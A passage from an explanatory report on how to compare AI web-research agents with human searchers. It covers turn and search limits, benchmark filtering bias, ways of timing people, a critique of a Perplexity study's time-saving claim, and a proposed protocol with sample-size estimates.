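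Every model became more accurate each time the turn limit rose. For Claude Opus 5, going from 1 to 5 turns cost about $1.21 per additional correct answer ($0.37 / 0.307), and going from 5 to 25 cost about $2.13 ($0.48 / 0.225). Time hardly increased for most models, and GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly slower with one turn than with 25.

The limits apply to turns, and one turn can include several searches. OpenRouter does not report how many turns the models used. As in its WideSearch test, the agents read only excerpts, so they may have needed more searches.

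The runs also cover different numbers of questions. The 25-turn result for Claude Opus 5 comes from 573 questions, while Luna's comes from 100. A very low turn limit can also end a run before the agent answers. In one published example with a single turn, the agent ran two searches and stopped without answering. Some of the improvement from 1 to 5 turns may therefore come from having enough turns to answer, but this is less likely to explain the gains from 5 to 25.

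### When a higher limit helps little

Older agents sometimes gained much less. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10, 30 or 100 calls for each of its two tools, searching and opening pages.

| Limit per tool | BrowseComp accuracy | Searches made | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | $0.052 |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | $0.080 |
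| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | $0.099 |

Raising the search limit from 10 to 30 made the agent search about 75% more but barely improved its accuracy. At a limit of 100, the agent left most of its searches unused, so the result does not show how accurate it would be if it ran all 100.

The researchers then showed the agent how many calls it had left after each step. With a limit of 10, this agent scored 12.8%, about the same as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and made only 8.5 searches.

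They also built a system that checks each proposed answer, then either continues or tries another approach. It scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, and 24.6% when it used the remaining calls for new attempts. Additional searches helped when used to look for alternatives, although GISA's repeated attempts show that choosing the right answer among several can be hard.

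An agent can become more accurate without searching much more. *Question's Gambit* (2026) prepares material for the agent before its normal search begins. This raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by 5.5 to 10.9 points, while the agent itself made a similar number of searches. The preparation takes extra work, and with GPT-5.5 one part of it alone required an average of 9.6 model calls.

### Removing searches to find the waste

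The most direct test is to remove some searches and see whether accuracy changes. Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the same agent in *CRISP*. They rewarded the first only for correct answers, also penalized the second for using tools, and rewarded the third when a larger share of its steps contributed evidence.

| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
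| Correct answers only | 36.22% | 30.95 |
| Penalty for all tool use | 29.40% | 21.15 |
| Reward for useful steps | 35.69% | 26.28 |

The third version took 15% fewer turns and answered only about one fewer question correctly out of roughly 250. At least some of the original searches were therefore unnecessary, although a small loss of accuracy is hard to rule out. The general penalty cut turns by 32%, but accuracy fell by almost seven points, so it evidently discouraged some useful searches.

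The third version made 5.5 fewer searches per question but opened more pages, 1.95 instead of 1.15. Its efficiency came partly from replacing some searches with reading.

In another test, Mo and colleagues took 100 runs on difficult academic questions, removed the final answers and let the agent continue from different parts of its earlier work. The agent scored 35% with all the earlier steps and 33% with only the steps that a model had labelled as useful. With only the steps labelled redundant, it scored 27% and needed more turns. The labels seem to identify some wasted steps, but the difference between 35% and 33% is only two questions.

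On BrowseComp, the model labelled only 34% of the steps in the original agent's successful runs as useful. Many of the other steps may have been reasonable attempts that happened to find nothing, and a step's usefulness is easier to judge after a run than during it. Training removed 15% of turns with little loss, and more may be removable.

Searches can do harm as well as waste money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones.

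## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

The choice of questions alone can put either an agent or a group of people far ahead, even when both search equally well. The way researchers time people can distort a comparison of speed just as much. If only a few people take the test, their results may not apply to people in general.

### Filtering the questions

Benchmark builders usually want hard questions, so many test candidate questions on a model or a person and discard any that are solved. This lowers the score of whichever side was used for the test. MERRIN, for instance, discarded questions that ChatGPT solved, and LiveBrowseComp discarded ones that people solved.

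Suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate questions. Half are easy for the agent and half are hard. The same is true for people, but the two easy halves only partly overlap. The agent and people each have a 90% chance of solving a question that is easy for them and a 10% chance of solving one that is hard for them.

| Number of questions | Agent's chance | Person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 90% |
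| 200 | 90% | 10% |
| 200 | 10% | 90% |
| 300 | 10% | 10% |

The agent and the human searchers both average 50% on the full set. The researchers let the agent try every question once, then drop the ones it gets right. The next table shows the expected scores if both sides make a fresh attempt at the remaining questions, along with the results of other filters.

| Questions kept | Number | Agent | People |
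|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Those the agent failed | 500 | 18.0% | 43.6% |
| Those a person failed | 500 | 43.6% | 18.0% |
| Those both failed | 282 | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Two equally able sides end up 25.6 points apart, and which one leads depends on the filter. This happens even if the person who did the filtering doesn't take the final test, because everyone in the example finds the same questions easy. Filtering against both sides keeps them tied but leaves mostly questions that neither can answer.

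Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves a related result for benchmarks filtered by a panel of models. If the filter drops any question that at least half of the panel solves, one model's vote matters only when the others are a single vote short of that threshold. The question is then dropped if the model solves it and kept otherwise, so the model's own vote can lower its score on the remaining questions but never raise it. The proof applies only when researchers score the same answers they used for filtering, but on BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, Li also found the penalty in answers to a differently worded prompt.

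A filter against a model loses much of its effect once better models arrive. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered multiple-choice legal questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% from the answer options alone. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of them the same way. People's abilities change much more slowly, so a filter against people probably keeps its effect for years. An old benchmark that once favoured people may no longer do so. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) used 1,839 answers from 172 people to check whether several question sets were harder for models than for people, and found that models did better than people on one of them, Bamboogle.

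Filtering a test by removing the questions that a model answers correctly also raises the share of bad questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language datasets against 18 models. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The filter kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed about the answer.

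Questions with wrong reference answers should accumulate in the same way, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong and the question is kept. If 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the filtering model solves 90% of the other 950 questions, 145 questions remain. The 50 with wrong reference answers then make up 34% of the benchmark instead of 5%, and people and agents can be marked correct on them only by making the same mistake.

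Researchers can measure the bias by testing both sides on a random sample of the questions they dropped. If W is the share of candidates dropped, the gap between the two sides follows an identity that Li uses for comparing models:

gap on all questions = (1 − W) × gap on kept questions + W × gap on dropped questions

In the invented example, people lead by 25.6 points on the questions the agent failed and trail by 25.6 on the ones it solved, so the overall gap is zero.

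The identity also gives a rough idea of how fragile a published result is. HyperBrowseComp's builders dropped 77 of 500 candidates that models could answer without the internet, so W is 0.154. People's inconclusive lead of 6.7 points over Gemini on the remaining questions would disappear if Gemini led by about 37 points on the dropped ones:

0.846 × 6.7 / 0.154 ≈ 37

That is quite possible, since at least one model had answered each of them from memory.

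### Timing a person

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, compiled human times for 753 search and coding tasks, most of them measured with a stopwatch. To measure task difficulty, they asked for each person's "BEST" time. On search tasks, people read the question slowly before starting the clock and stopped it as soon as they found the answer, before typing it. They could paste the question's text into a search engine that was already open. The instructions give 4 seconds as an example time for finding Miley Cyrus's occupation.

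An agent's run time normally includes reading the question and writing the answer, so comparing it with these stopwatch times would favour people. The difference hardly matters on a half-hour task but could double the time for a ten-second one. People could also take the answer from an AI summary above the search results, so some of the shortest times may partly reflect the speed of an AI product.

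A more serious problem for comparisons is that Alazraki and colleagues kept only the times of correct answers. Suppose that three people solve a question in 5 minutes each and two others give wrong answers after 20 minutes each. The average for correct answers is 5 minutes, but the group spent 55 minutes to get three of them:

(3 × 5 + 2 × 20) / 3 ≈ 18 minutes per correct answer

The researchers also removed times more than two standard deviations from the task's average. If they calculated the standard deviation from the task's own times, this rule could not remove any from a task with five or fewer, because no value in a set of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. They aimed for at least three recorded times per task, so an interrupted session could have stayed in the average on many tasks.

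Other methods have their own errors. Self-reported times, such as those from MERRIN's students, are often rounded to the minute. Logs of clicks, page loads or edits have exact timestamps, but a gap may mean the person was reading carefully or taking a break.

Some human times are partly guesses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) assigns eight hours to each of six research tasks because people had a fixed eight-hour limit and were told to get the best score they could. For some other tasks without a proper human test, it estimates the time from quality-control runs or similar tasks. People working on the six research tasks had AI tools, so their scores don't show what they could do without them.

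A time limit can make a difference in speed look smaller than it is. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people reproduced the results of published code either by hand or with an AI agent. Working by hand took an estimated 2.11 times as long. But 5 of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with an agent did. The limit cut those five sessions short, so the true ratio is probably higher.

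### The claim that agents cut task time by 87%

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) claim in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* that agents cut task time by 87% and cost by 94%. They compared two products from the AI company Perplexity: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. To match tasks, they used 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user had sent nearly identical first messages to both products. They estimated that a person took an average of 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer.

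The 269 minutes is an estimate. According to Yang's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers did not observe how long people would take, but estimated it in three ways. For the main estimate, they sorted the agent's actions into searching and "doing", assumed that Search would handle the searching, and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each remaining action. They also asked a language model for estimates and interviewed 25 active users of Computer, who recalled their old workflows as 5 to 300 times slower.

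The 36 minutes are partly an assumption too. Computer ran for an average of 26 minutes per session, and the researchers added an assumed 10 minutes for human oversight.

Estimating human time from the agent's actions can exaggerate the time saved. If the agent creates a file it doesn't need or repeats a step, the estimate includes the time a person would take to do the same. A real person might have found a shorter way or settled for a simpler result.

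Even so, the agent may well be much faster on these tasks. Yang reports that Computer would keep its advantage even if the estimated times for human actions were almost seven times too high, and describes the figures as approximate orders of magnitude. But the figures aren't evidence about who is faster at web research, because they compare the agent with a person whose AI search product does the searching.

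The study of Perplexity's AI agents didn't check whether their results were correct. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, the researchers judged quality by whether the user's next message showed dissatisfaction, for example by correcting the agent or asking again, so a user who didn't notice a mistake counted as satisfied.

Neither the paper's abstract nor the blog post lists a funder. Perplexity supplied the data and evidently contributed much of the work, since three of the four authors are its employees. The lead author, Jeremy Yang, works at Harvard Business School.

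*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed people and agents on the same tasks. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. That figure leaves out every task the agents failed, along with the time somebody would then need to redo it. Across all tasks, people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two versions of one agent cost $0.94 and $2.39.

### How much people differ from one another

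A single human reference number can hide large differences between people. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that book rides for customers by talking to them and calling tools. Three people took the agent's role on each of 58 tasks, and their median number of tool calls became the reference for that task. The three people's counts differed by about 2 calls on average, and the average reference was 7.5 calls.

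On one task, the three people made 16, 19 and 24 calls, so the reference was 19. *RideWay* multiplies a successful agent's score by about 0.884 for each call above the reference. By that rule, the person with 24 calls would score about 0.54 (0.884⁵), even without extra messages to the customer. An agent with the same score might therefore be as efficient as an ordinary person.

People also disagreed about whether extra tool calls are a fault. Han and colleagues showed annotators pairs of successful runs and asked which was more efficient. Annotators chose the run with more calls in 11 of the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls and had a clear preference. Some extra calls were useful checks. In web research, too, checking a second source takes another search but may catch an error.

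*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences between people on tasks that involved operating one part of a web page, such as a slider or a date picker. Three people completed the same 278 tasks. On average, each needed 1.05 times as many actions as the median of the other two. On the tasks they solved, agents needed 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as the human median, so their extra effort was clearly larger than the variation between people.

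People have little room to differ on these tasks, because the median task takes only two actions. Each person also did every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter successful attempt, which removes many mistakes and detours. The agents' figures come from single attempts.

People probably differ more on web research than on the tasks in *RideWay* and *ComponentBench*, neither of which tests it. Two people researching a question can take completely different routes to the same answer, and in Mind2Web 2, one person often succeeded where another had failed.

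Agents also vary from run to run, even when their average stays the same. Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice on the 278 tasks, giving it only screenshots. It solved 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome in the second run.

### A protocol for comparing agents and people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. It proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample can show whether an agent beats a typical adult, but a company deciding whether to replace its researchers should test professional researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to report how they recruited people, how much time they allowed, how long people took, and any important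 differences between the human and AI tests.

A protocol for web research could build on these recommendations:

1. Write the questions to a fixed recipe, such as three steps with one video source. Check that each answer is correct and reachable, but never drop a question because an agent or a person solved it. If the set turns out too easy, change the recipe and write a new one.
2. Give both sides the same instructions and access to the same kinds of evidence, including images and video. Use a search engine without AI summaries, so that people don't have to ignore them.
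3. Have at least three people and three agent runs attempt each question. The people should not have written any of the questions.
4. Announce the same time cap to both sides. Start the clock when the question appears and stop it when the searcher submits an answer.
5. Count individual queries and opened pages for both sides. Keep opened pages separate from URLs that only appeared in search results, so that measures such as source precision have the same denominator.
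6. Log every attempt, including failures and abandoned searches, and publish the logs.
7. Report accuracy at several time caps, such as 5, 15 and 45 minutes, together with the cost at each.

Each time cap needs its own test, because cutting longer sessions off afterwards is not equivalent to running them under the cap. The comparison should report cost as well as time, because an agent can run many searches in parallel and do far more work than a person in five minutes.

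### How many questions and people are needed

When both sides answer the same questions, the number needed to detect a gap d is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × s / d²

Here s is the share of questions that exactly one side answers correctly. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In HyperBrowseComp's human test, exactly one side was right on 12 of 30 questions, so s was 0.4. For a 10-point gap:

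n ≈ 7.84 × 0.4 / 0.10² ≈ 314 questions

With the same s, a test of 50 questions, the size of MERRIN's, can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. A test of 30 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 32 points or more.

Adding questions to a study can't make up for testing too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap in accuracy, a study needs a standard error of at most about 3.6 points (10 / 2.8). If people's individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five people has a standard error of at least 4.5 points (10 / √5), however many questions they answer. With 30 people, the error from differences between people falls to 1.8 points, and the study needs about 425 questions if one person answers each.

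Using three people and three agent runs per question reduces the number of questions needed, because lucky and unlucky attempts partly cancel out. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, the reduction would be a little over a quarter. If the same reduction applies here, the study needs about 310 questions and 930 human answers, or 31 from each of 30 people.

These 930 answers would take about 64 hours and cost about $1,300 at $20 an hour if people spent 4.1 minutes per question, as the students in MERRIN did. They would take almost 1,400 hours and cost about $28,000 if people spent 89.5 minutes per question, the human average on HyperBrowseComp. Each additional time cap would require another 930 answers.
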